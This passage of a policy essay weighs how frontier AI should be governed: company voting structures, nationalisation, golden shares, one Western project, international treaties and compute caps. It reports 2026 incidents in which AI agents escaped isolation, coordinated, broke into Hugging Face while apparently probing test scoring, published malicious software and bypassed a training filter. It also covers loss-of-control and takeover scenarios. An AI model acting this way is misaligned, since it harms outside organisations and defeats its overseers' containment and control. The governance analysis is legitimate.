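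According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, the seven founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a majority of the founders decides how to use it. Four people can therefore outvote everyone else on those matters. The founders' ordinary shares, listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, total about 1.7 billion, or roughly an eighth of the company. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

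This structure protects Anthropic's leaders from shareholders who want faster profits, but it leaves the trust weak if the founders are the problem.

It also doesn't protect Anthropic from its suppliers. The Tech Portal reports that the company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at the rate it earned in the third quarter of 2026. A long pause would leave it paying for computers it was not fully using. But it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing, and only $70 billion of the commitments fall due within a year, so it could afford a pause of some months.

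### Break-ins, pauses and promises

The companies' conduct in 2026 is better evidence than their charters. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR, which investigated, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but according to its own technical report, OpenAI did not work out that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July.

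On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests that went back to April. In one case Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

Both companies then slowed some of their work. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got past a filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and within days said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1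 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

These decisions put OpenAI at a disadvantage to its closest rivals. Anthropic had released a new model six days before the *Journal*'s report, and Google announced one two days after it. No law required OpenAI to hold back. Even if it did so to avoid lawsuits and regulation, that would still mean outside pressure can make companies careful.

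OpenAI also failed to contain its agents, and took a week after the attack ended to identify them as the likely culprits. Both companies slowed down after their systems had caused trouble. They chose how long to pause and what would count as safe enough to resume, and outsiders mostly had to take their word for it. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the foundation or the trust influenced these decisions.

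Anthropic weakened its most important promise before any of this happened. In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that pledge in the version that took effect on 24 February, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

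A serious argument for the change is that if the most careful company stops alone, less careful ones may reach dangerous capabilities first. But every company in a close race can make this argument, and then none of them would stop. The new policy drops the old pledge in a close race, which is when the pledge was most valuable.

In September Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the whole industry to slow down, arguing that even an extra year or two to work on alignment could greatly reduce the danger (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators whether or not other companies do, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. On the day of the listing, Amodei went further and promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that Anthropic's systems are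 safe (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The promise is welcome, but it includes no test outsiders could use to tell whether the company had broken it.

At the White House on 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. President Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The accord may still spread good habits to the weaker companies, and breaking a public promise is embarrassing, but it does not give anyone outside a company the power to stop a training run.

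OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation three weeks before it signed. Companies sometimes ask for rules that would burden smaller rivals more than themselves, so OpenAI's motives may be mixed. It would still be odd for a government to rely on voluntary restraint when a leading company says restraint should be compulsory.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The company would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person deciding. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow any lawful use.

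On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept, and Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk. Officials normally reserve that label for suppliers that a foreign enemy might use for sabotage or spying. Hegseth eventually used two supply-chain laws, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on the night of 27 February. It accepted all lawful uses and said that the contract's references to existing law, together with OpenAI's technical safeguards, would rule out the same two practices.

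Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the two laws have different routes of appeal. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, suspended the measures before her, finding that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the other law while it considered the case. On 27 August the San Francisco court ruled in its final judgment that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026).

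The Pentagon had a good argument that elected officials should decide. Voters elect the President, Congress writes the laws of war and surveillance, and nobody elected Amodei. A chief executive who can forbid autonomous weapons could later forbid something most voters want, perhaps in the middle of a war.

Anthropic's best reply is that the law has not caught up with what AI can do. American agencies can buy data about people's movements and browsing from brokers without a warrant. Searching a whole country's data by hand would take far too many analysts, but AI could do it cheaply. "Any lawful use" therefore permits more than legislators intended. Anthropic was also offering a product on stated terms, and a customer who dislikes the terms can buy elsewhere.

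The San Francisco court protected Anthropic from punishment for its views, but it did not decide which uses were right, and the Pentagon remained free to buy from another company. A company's refusal therefore restrains the military only if every other company with a good enough model also refuses. OpenAI's agreement shows how quickly another supplier may step in.

Even so, the dispute supports the claim that private companies can check a government. Anthropic could refuse in public, explain why and go to court, which an official in a secret government laboratory could not easily do. The dispute also shows that refusing can hurt a company, and a smaller one might have given in. Congress could settle the matter better than either side by deciding which military uses of AI are lawful.

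### Bostrom's plan to let the world buy in

Under Bostrom's Open Global Investment model, individuals, pension funds, charities and foreign governments could buy shares in the companies building AGI, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. A company's home government could still regulate it, but would promise not to nationalise it, impose special taxes on it or force foreign shareholders to sell.

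Bostrom relies on company and property law because it is old, familiar and widely respected, so it may survive a crisis better than an institution invented for AGI. Politicians and wealthy people who owned shares would have a reason to oppose seizing the company. Rival states would gain something from its success, which might make them a little less eager to race or sabotage it. He doesn't expect this to persuade China to give up its own projects.

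He supports the claim about fairness with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for stock ownership worldwide. If the US government owned AGI outright and every American had an equal stake, the 4.2% of humanity who are American would own all of it, and the coefficient would be about 0.96. By this measure, ownership of a publicly traded company is less unequal than ownership of an American national project.

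But that comparison assumes that control follows ownership, and at Anthropic it doesn't. Suppose people around the world held Anthropic's ordinary shares as unequally as they hold stocks in general, with a coefficient of 0.91. Those shares carry only 49.9% of the votes, and seven founders hold the rest. The coefficient for votes would then be 1 − 0.499 × (1 − 0.91), or about 0.96, the same as for the national project. Bostrom wants profits and votes to be widely spread, but in his example founders can hold shares with a thousand votes each.

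The listing was fairly open by industry standards. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offered shares for ordinary investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). That is about 1.5% of the company, with less than 1% of the votes.

Bostrom compares his model with three others. One is a government-run effort like the Manhattan Project. Another follows CERN, the European physics laboratory that its member states run jointly. The last follows Intelsat, a consortium of governments that built a worldwide satellite network.

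| Model | Who owns it | What Bostrom sees in its favour | What he sees against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Global Investment | Private and public investors worldwide | Close to current practice, so it can start at once; needs no huge public budget | Poor people have little say; rivals may build their own AGI anyway |
| Manhattan Project | One government | The government has direct control | Shuts out the rest of the world; could concentrate power in the security services |
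| CERN | Member states | Fairer to other countries; great powers may accept it more readily | Slow to set up; hard to keep secrets with staff from many countries |
| Intelsat | Member states, with votes based mainly on investment and use | Combines a financial return with shared control | Private investors cannot join; the Soviet Union built a rival system |

Bostrom sensibly compares each model with realistic alternatives, but his own model depends on a promise that may itself be unrealistic. The US government would have to be strong enough to stop a dangerous training run, yet firmly bound not to seize the company when AGI made it enormously valuable. Bostrom suggests putting data centres in several countries and giving foreign governments electronic keys. With nine keyholders, for example, the American data centres might need signals from at least four to keep running, so any six could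 shut them down if the US government broke its word. It is hard to imagine an American President accepting that arrangement.

Foreign shareholders might also own part of a company whose products they could not use. Bostrom foresaw that the United States might restrict exports of powerful AI, and a year later it did so with its order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Wide shareholding could also make safety harder. People who own AGI shares have a reason to oppose expropriation, but many would oppose an expensive pause for the same reason. If pension funds depended on AGI companies, a regulator who stopped a training run could anger millions of voters. Bostrom also accepts that rules would lag behind a very fast-moving technology, so the outcome would depend heavily on the values and competence of whoever was in charge, and his model is better suited to spreading the gains from AGI than to selecting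 those people.

### Nationalisation

In May 2026, Taimur Baig, chief economist of the Singaporean bank DBS, and Anthony Annett, a former International Monetary Fund economist, argued for nationalising parts of the AI industry. Khanna (2026) sets out their argument in *Who should own AI?* before answering it. Baig and Annett compare AI to nuclear technology, which can also be very useful or cause a catastrophe, and which states everywhere control. They add that a few companies are building systems that whole economies may depend on, and that this economic power can become political power. They also think the public deserves a dividend, because public money paid for decades of the underlying research and the models learned from data that everyone helped to create.

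Khanna replies that AI, unlike uranium, has already spread across borders. He expects state-run laboratories to be slower and less inventive, because bureaucracies reward caution. He also distinguishes frontier models from the chips and data centres they run on and the thousands of applications that use them. The safety argument applies mainly to frontier models, so nationalising a company that makes delivery software would achieve nothing.

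His point about speed is partly an argument for nationalisation, since someone who thinks AI is moving too fast to control might welcome a slowdown at the leading laboratories. But a government that had just taken over a laboratory to beat a rival would be unlikely to slow it, and foreign companies would carry on. The fairness argument has a simpler answer, since a tax on profits could fund a public dividend without the government running the laboratories.

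Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed partial nationalisation. His bill would impose a one-time 50% tax, paid in stock, on the largest AI companies, and the government would use its votes and board seats to block decisions it thought harmful, according to the Cato Institute (2026). The Trump administration has been exploring smaller stakes, and Mint reported in June that it was discussing one with OpenAI. Even a small stake can bring a lot of influence. The Council on Foreign Relations observes that the US government already behaves like an activist investor in companies where it owns only a small share.

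Part-ownership would give the state a conflict of interest. Suppose the government owned half of a $2 trillion company, and withdrawing an unsafe model would reduce the company's value by 10%. Ordering the withdrawal would cost the public fund $100 billion, and the officials responsible would have to explain the loss to voters. *Don’t Put the Government on the Cap Table*, from the free-market International Center for Law & Economics, adds that the government would part-own companies that influence what Americans read and believe. An administration could use that position to favour its own views without giving a formal order.

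Full nationalisation may be unlikely. *Soft Nationalization* argues that a new Manhattan Project is unrealistic because private investors have put more than $1 trillion into frontier AI, the industry employs tens of thousands of people, and its products already affect the whole economy. It predicts that the government will add controls gradually as security worries grow.

### Golden shares and public utilities

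A golden share lets a government veto certain decisions without owning the whole company. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* describes proposals for one that the government could use when an AI company threatened public safety. A veto would have been useful in June, when officials who feared Fable 5 had to rely on export law. The veto could also apply to training and internal use.

It is difficult to confine the veto to its purpose. The US government obtained a golden share in U.S. Steel on national security grounds when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company in 2025. A few months later, according to press reports, the Commerce Secretary threatened to use the share to stop U.S. Steel from halting work at a mill in Illinois. A government with a similar share in an AI company could demand a favour in return for approving a release. R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* therefore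 treats golden shares as another form of government control that endangers innovation and free expression. A statute could reduce the danger by limiting the veto to specific safety tests and requiring the government to defend each use in court.

Public utilities offer a different model. Kim points to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal company that grew out of a wartime dam and factories. Congress rejected Henry Ford's bid for them in the 1920s and later put them under public control, which helped bring cheap electricity to the region. *National Security Case for AI* (2024) similarly proposes that the government own some computing power, data and AI models, and regulate private AI companies much as it regulates utilities, to protect competition and prevent abuses of power.

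Utility regulation works best for a product that changes slowly. Regulators can set a fair price for electricity because a kilowatt-hour is the same every year, whereas an AI model may be out of date within months. Utility regulation can also encourage overinvestment. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in 1962 that a utility has this incentive if regulators let it earn more on its capital than the capital costs. An AI company under such rules could raise its profits by building more data centres, which people worried about the pace of AI would not want.

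Public ownership doesn't guarantee care either. In 2008 a dike failed at one of the TVA's coal plants and released more than a billion gallons of ash slurry. A public AI laboratory could still train experts who know enough to challenge the companies' claims, and let researchers use large models without needing a company's permission. But if it also tried to build the most capable models, it would become another competitor.

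## Should the steward be one national project, several, or a group of countries?

A public laboratory would not have to compete with the AI companies if the government merged them into it. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project* (2024, updated March 2025), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare one centralised project, which would replace all the developers in the United States and allied countries, with several projects under government regulation. They ask how each arrangement would affect racing, the concentration of power and the risk of theft.

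### Would a merger slow the race?

A merger would end the race between Western companies, but Hadshar and Davidson think it might improve safety only a little. Regulators could slow all the companies at once without a merger, and teams inside a single project could still race each other. A merger would also lose some benefits of competition. Companies look for faults in their rivals' systems, as Amazon did with Fable 5, and they publish safety research partly to look more responsible than their rivals.

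The effect on China is harder to predict. A single project could pool the West's chips and extend its lead over China. The project could then slow down between human-level AI and superintelligence, when Hadshar and Davidson think safety work is especially valuable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If pooling the chips doubled that lead, the project could spend up to a year on safety without falling behind.

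But China might respond to the merger by merging its own developers, trying harder to steal the model, or blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. If China stole the weights, the United States would lose most of that year's lead. The American project might also move more slowly than the companies had, because it would have more bureaucracy and fewer competing ideas. And a President who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would find it hard to order a pause while the project was winning.

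A larger lead therefore calms a race only if the leader uses it to slow down and the rival expects that. If the rival expects the leader to seek dominance, it makes the race worse. Hadshar and Davidson guess that centralising would intensify the race with China, though they say they would be wrong if China lacked the chips to respond.

### Power and theft

A single project would have more chips, money and staff than any company has now. Fewer outsiders would know enough to expose its misconduct, and it would have no rivals forcing it to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI. A President can also supervise one project much more closely than five.

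The government could limit the damage by letting the project do only the initial training and safety tests, and leaving companies to adapt and sell the models. Hadshar and Davidson think such rules would be less reliable than competition. Competing companies lose customers if they keep their best models to themselves, but only a policy would stop a monopoly from doing so, and the government can change that policy.

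Security looks like the best argument for a merger. One project has fewer systems to defend and could get the government's strongest protection. But spies would try harder and sooner to break into it, and a very large project has more employees to bribe and more buildings to enter. The government could also help several companies reach the higher security levels without merging them. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger would probably do more to protect model weights from less capable thieves than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have a stronger motive after a merger.

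They tentatively conclude that centralising would do more harm than good, mainly because it concentrates power. They call their work a rough research note and say that nobody should be very confident that a merger would be good. They also think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. That seems right, since a monopoly with real checks could easily be safer than five companies under a weak regulator.

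Rising training costs may reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. Some people think these costs will lead to a merger, but Hadshar and Davidson reply that two projects can survive as long as AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train. If training costs $100 billion and the market is worth $250 billion, two equal competitors would each earn $125 billion and cover their costs.

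### More projects, more chances of disaster

The strongest reply to Hadshar and Davidson is that if one misaligned superintelligence could kill or disempower everyone, each extra project adds another chance of that happening. Scher and colleagues see the danger this way, though they conclude that nobody should build superintelligence yet.

Suppose each of five projects independently has a 5% chance of building such a system. The chance that at least one of them builds one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A single project would be the worse choice only if its own chance were higher than that, which is more than four times the chance for each of the five.

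The projects would not fail independently, because they use similar methods and hire from the same pool of researchers, so they might all miss the same flaw. If they always failed together, five projects would be no more dangerous than one. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems both broke into other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. Having two developers meant more incidents, but the failures were similar enough to suggest shared causes.

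The calculation also assumes that one failure is enough to cause disaster. If several projects had equally strong systems, the others might detect and contain a misaligned one, a safeguard that a single project would lack. This safeguard would fail if the first project to automate its research left the rest far behind. A Western merger also wouldn't leave the world with one project. If it provoked a Chinese crash programme, at least two projects would be rushing.

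Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10% and accept that a higher figure could change their conclusion. Someone who puts the risk at 40% should care more about reducing the number of projects and the pressure on them, and less about who holds power afterwards.

### The Manhattan trap

People who want the United States to race to superintelligence assume that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that, if they are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

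A project that could disarm China's nuclear forces would give China a reason to attack American data centres before the project was finished. China might use cyberattacks or conventional missiles and hope to keep the war limited. Security good enough to stop spies from stealing the model would give China more reason to attack, while weaker security would let China keep up and leave the United States with little gain.

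Even if the project avoids a war, losing control of its system would be a catastrophe, because a system strong enough to defeat every other army could also defeat its owner's. The system would also have to improve very fast to stay ahead of rivals, which would leave little time to find out whether methods of control still work. If control succeeded, the few people directing the system would have the same advantage over Congress and the courts as over foreign armies, so the race could end the democracy it was meant to defend.

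Katzke and Futerman then use game theory to ask whether countries can avoid the race. They assign each outcome a value:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10 for each | 0 for the United States, 2 for China |
| **United States races** | 2 for the United States, 0 for China | 1 for each |

In this game, called a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same, whereas in the better-known prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Let p be the probability the United States assigns to China holding back. Holding back is worth 10p to the United States, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is therefore better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%.

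That result depends heavily on the numbers, which are only illustrative. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the United States should hold back only if it thought China more likely than not to do the same. If it were worth more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. The argument is therefore most persuasive to leaders who think winning the race would be nearly as bad as losing it. Katzke and Futerman admit that some leaders might not think so. A President who saw a 10% chance of losing control of an American superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China would build one if America didn't, might rationally go ahead.

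They expect verification to make up for the lack of trust, partly because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. This is less convincing in 2026. Companies use the same models and data centres to sell coding help and to do AI research, so inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing as well as where they were. The argument also doesn't cover slower competition. If AI brings military and economic gains gradually, no single project threatens to disarm anyone, so governments have less reason to agree to stop.

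### The plan to share control of the bomb

The United States has proposed international control of a decisive weapon before. The Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946, which Oppenheimer helped write, called for an international authority to control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make bomb material.

The report argued that inspection alone would fail. If countries ran their own plants, inspectors would have to guess whether each one was for electricity or for weapons. If only the authority could run them, any national plant would be a clear violation. The authority would also spread its plants around the world, so a country that seized the ones on its own soil would not gain a large lead.

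President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan at the United Nations that June. Baruch added punishments for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto. Under the plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy the bombs first, and refused to give up its veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

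Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the episode in 2021 for lessons about other powerful technologies. They found that radical plans for international control can win broad support, though that support may be weak or cynical. Some American officials liked the plan mainly because it would put the blame on Moscow, and Stalin was already building a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe also think secrecy may have done harm, and they describe a government that muddled through more than it followed a strategy.

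With AI, countries would probably disagree again about which step comes first. The leading country would want working inspections before giving anything up, while the country behind would want the leader to stop before admitting inspectors itself.

### Four models for AI

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman and two colleagues, proposed an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The new inspectorate would audit any AI project above a certain size and could restrict how developers used their systems. Other writers want a shared laboratory like CERN. The philosopher William MacAskill models his proposal on the satellite consortium Intelsat in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Belfield proposes a partnership between the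 United States, its allies and leading companies.

| | Inspectorate | Shared laboratory | Intelsat-style project | Allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Sets standards and inspects other people's projects | Builds expensive research equipment for its members | Pays companies to build AGI, and shares the profits | Trains frontier models with companies |
| Membership | As many countries as possible | Countries that join and pay | Nine founders; other countries and large companies can buy in | The United States, allied democracies and companies |
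| Voting | One vote per country in the IAEA's General Conference | One vote per country in CERN's Council | Votes follow shares; the United States has 52% | Washington decides after consulting allies |
| Enforcement | Reports violations; other countries could withhold chips | None over outsiders | Cuts offenders out of AI trade; kill switches and divided weights restrain members | Controls on chip exports; allies can leave |

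An inspectorate is the easiest to build gradually. The IAEA's first rules covered only small reactors, and it now has 178 member countries. Belfield proposes that buyers of advanced chips should first have to pass inspection. This could work better for AI than for uranium, because many steps in making advanced chips involve only one to three companies, while sensitive nuclear goods have between six and 59 manufacturers each. But an inspectorate would not end the race to build advanced AI, and some countries will evade it. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the IAEA's inspections support, and North Korea left it. The world has survived those failures, but it might not survive even one failure of an AI inspectorate if a single superintelligence could be fatal.

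CERN's members share the cost of machines that none of them could easily afford alone, and frontier AI is similarly expensive. Belfield still thinks CERN is a poor model for AI, because particle physics has few military uses and rivals can work on it together. He considers a joint American and Chinese AI project neither feasible nor desirable.

His own partnership resembles the programme that built the F-35 fighter, in which allies share costs and work but the United States leads. He expects allies to influence decisions by objecting or threatening to leave. They have leverage because the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan make essential chips and chip-making machines. But the Asian allies depend on the United States for defence against China, so they could hardly leave.

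The order against Fable 5 and the request to withhold new models from UK AISI are a warning to those allies that consultation may not protect countries without a vote. The F-35 programme is also notorious for delays and overspending, which would be a serious problem for a project that needed to stay ahead of China.

### Counting the votes

MacAskill would give allies votes, but mostly on a short list of major decisions, such as when to deploy a model and what values to train it to follow. The United States would control the other decisions with its 52% of the votes. The other founders would be Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would need the project's approval for any training run above 10²⁷ computing operations.

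Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty that requires two-thirds of the vote share for a major decision, such as deploying a new model. The eight other founders hold 15% of the shares between them. Countries in good standing, which have not trained forbidden models or attacked members, hold 10%. Other investors can buy the last 23% in stages, but only countries can vote.

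If governments have bought the whole 23% and every share carries a vote, the United States has 52 of 100 votes and needs 15 more. The eight other founders together have exactly 15. The rule is a real check on the United States, because if even one of those founders refuses, it has to find votes elsewhere.

Other countries lose this check if the vote happens before anyone has bought the last 23%. Only 77 shares then carry votes, and 52 out of 77 is 67.5%, so the United States could deploy the model even if every other country objected. It would have the same majority if companies bought the whole 23%, because their shares carry no votes. Changing the treaty is also a major decision, so the United States could do that alone too.

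MacAskill's summary of the plan includes a second requirement that the draft treaty omits: two-thirds of the founders must agree. With that requirement, the United States would always need the support of five of its eight partners, and any four founders could block a decision. MacAskill expects many of his details to be wrong, and this omission is simple to fix, but negotiators in a hurry could easily make the same kind of mistake.

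The plan also has physical safeguards in case the United States ignores a vote. Half the data centres would be outside the country, and every founder would have access to kill switches. The project would encrypt the model weights and divide them so that unlocking them would require at least six founders.

Shamir's Secret Sharing is one way to divide a secret like this. In its simplest version, the secret is the point where a straight line crosses an axis, and each person receives a different point on the line. One point doesn't reveal the secret, because a line through it could cross the axis anywhere, but any two points determine the line and so reveal the secret. A more complicated curve can require six points.

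This protects the weights only in storage. The project has to unlock them to run the model, and American soldiers could seize a data centre while the model was running there. The kill switches are meant for that case, but MacAskill concedes that the United States might not accept them. He suggests letting each founder own some of the chips and destroy its own if others break the agreement.

*Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* presents Intelsat, a satellite consortium, as proof that governments can jointly build a commercially and strategically important technology. Its members started with an interim agreement in 1964, which gave the United States 61% of the votes, and negotiated a permanent one later. Bostrom objects that the Soviet Union built a rival satellite network. That network did little harm, but the objection is more serious for AI because a second AGI project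 could restart the race.

### If the project became a world government

In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill and Hadshar explain why voting rules could matter so much. If AGI led quickly to superintelligence, the first project to build it might become a world government without anyone planning it. The people who decided whom the AI should obey could build an army, disarm rivals and stop anyone else from catching up. MacAskill and Hadshar claim only that this is likely enough to affect how governments design a project.

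They draw several conclusions:

- **A government-led project.** Company boards have never had to restrain political power, and a chief executive with AGI might outwit or ignore them.
- **Several governments.** If one became authoritarian, the others could resist.
- **Democracies in charge.** They doubt that the United States would share power with the whole world, and they fear that authoritarian members would make a dictatorship more likely.
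- **A time limit.** People will understand the problem better later, and may have AI to help them. MacAskill's draft treaty requires a permanent arrangement within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes first.
- **Fixed, weighted votes.** If votes followed population, a country could gain power by creating huge numbers of digital citizens.

Their case for a coalition of democracies relies partly on how many times more people each step would represent. Moving from one ruler to 100 million represented people multiplies the number by 100 million, while moving from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it by only about ten, so they think the second step adds much less moral diversity. That may be true, but it gives little reason to think a coalition would be fair. Most of humanity would still be outside it, and those billions of people would not feel that they had already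 received most of the benefit.

The time limit is sensible but may be hard to enforce. A coalition that had become a world government would have to give up power voluntarily, and under MacAskill's rules the United States could block any new arrangement. Fixed votes have a similar weakness, because a founder that stopped being a democracy would keep its share of the vote.

The most serious objection is that countries outside the coalition might act against it before seeing how it behaves. MacAskill and Hadshar expect some to consider stealing model weights, cutting corners on safety to catch up, or bombing data centres. Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unjustified fear of a first strike can make governments quick to attack in a crisis. A coalition might look less threatening than the United States alone, since it would have more trouble planning an attack in secret. But if it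 included most of China's rivals and controlled China's chip supply, China might see it as more threatening.

MacAskill and Hadshar answer that the coalition should give outsiders large benefits and make credible promises to respect their sovereignty. Under MacAskill's proposed shares, the benefits would be modest. He would divide half of the 10% for countries in good standing equally among them and half by population. If every country qualified, India would get about 0.9% of the project, while the eight smaller founders would average about 1.9% each. It would be even harder to make the promises credible, because nobody could enforce them against a coalition with decisive power. Outsiders would have more reason to believe promises that took effect before AGI, such as allowing them to station inspectors or hold some of the keys.

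MacAskill has since become less sure that an international project is a good idea. He now thinks it more likely that a software-driven intelligence explosion would be fairly muted and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. Both changes weaken the case for such an unusual institution.

### Building no superintelligence for now

Under every model so far, somebody would build advanced AI, or inspectors would at least allow it. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute instead want an international agreement not to build superintelligence until scientists know how to do it safely. They think this could take decades. They argue that even a 10% risk of extinction would be intolerable, and that no inspector can certify a system as aligned when nobody knows how to align it. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already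 included a draft ban on dangerous AI, and tens of thousands of people signed a call for a prohibition in late 2025.

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition through an executive council. A technical body would supervise the limits:

| Size of training run, in computing operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Needs approval, monitoring and approved methods |
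| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden |

This draft's upper limit on computing is a thousand times lower than the one in MacAskill's treaty. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much computing as the draft would allow. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a stronger general one.

Inspectors would enforce the limits mainly by monitoring chips. Outside monitored buildings, nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, those chips perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need two years to reach the forbidden level. Intelligence agencies and police would search for undeclared chips.

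The draft also bans some AI research. Scher and colleagues regret this but consider it necessary. Better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to about a third each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, so a developer could achieve it without permission. Eventually people could do it on home computers. Inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that approved training runs used no new methods. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research.

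In 2023 OpenAI argued that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the concern is reasonable. The draft requires governments to watch researchers and concentrate chips in places they can control, which would help an authoritarian leader. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. Their reply is stronger if superintelligence is near. If it is 40 years away, governments would acquire these powers long before they needed them.

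The agreement would also have to cover every country. Scher and colleagues think that if only the United States and China stopped, another country would probably reach their level within a couple of years. The coalition would use sanctions and export controls against a country that refused to stop, and could eventually disrupt its projects in other ways. The draft doesn't specify these, but they could include sabotage or force, so an agreement meant to prevent a catastrophe could start a war. Stopping would also delay useful medicines and other discoveries, and people might die waiting for them.

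The plan may already be harder to carry out than when Scher and colleagues wrote it. They wanted to stop before AI could automate AI research, because after that, inspectors would need to control how people used existing models as well as how they trained new ones. If AI now does roughly as much of Anthropic's research as the company's figures suggest, a ban on training alone may soon be too weak.

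Scher and colleagues accept that governments are not ready to sign, and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could still drive countries towards a moratorium. This would require leaders to believe that superintelligence threatened them too, as in Katzke and Futerman's game.

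### Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a rule. They cite the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating the decision to launch, and think a weaker country that was losing ground might be tempted to copy it.

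Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that after President Trump's summit with Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The different names may mean little, since the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" for all AI.

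The incident channel could be useful soon. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power company during a test, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Washington could explain that it was an accident before Beijing treated it as an attack. A phone call can't prove what an AI system was doing, so Beijing would have to decide whether to believe the explanation.

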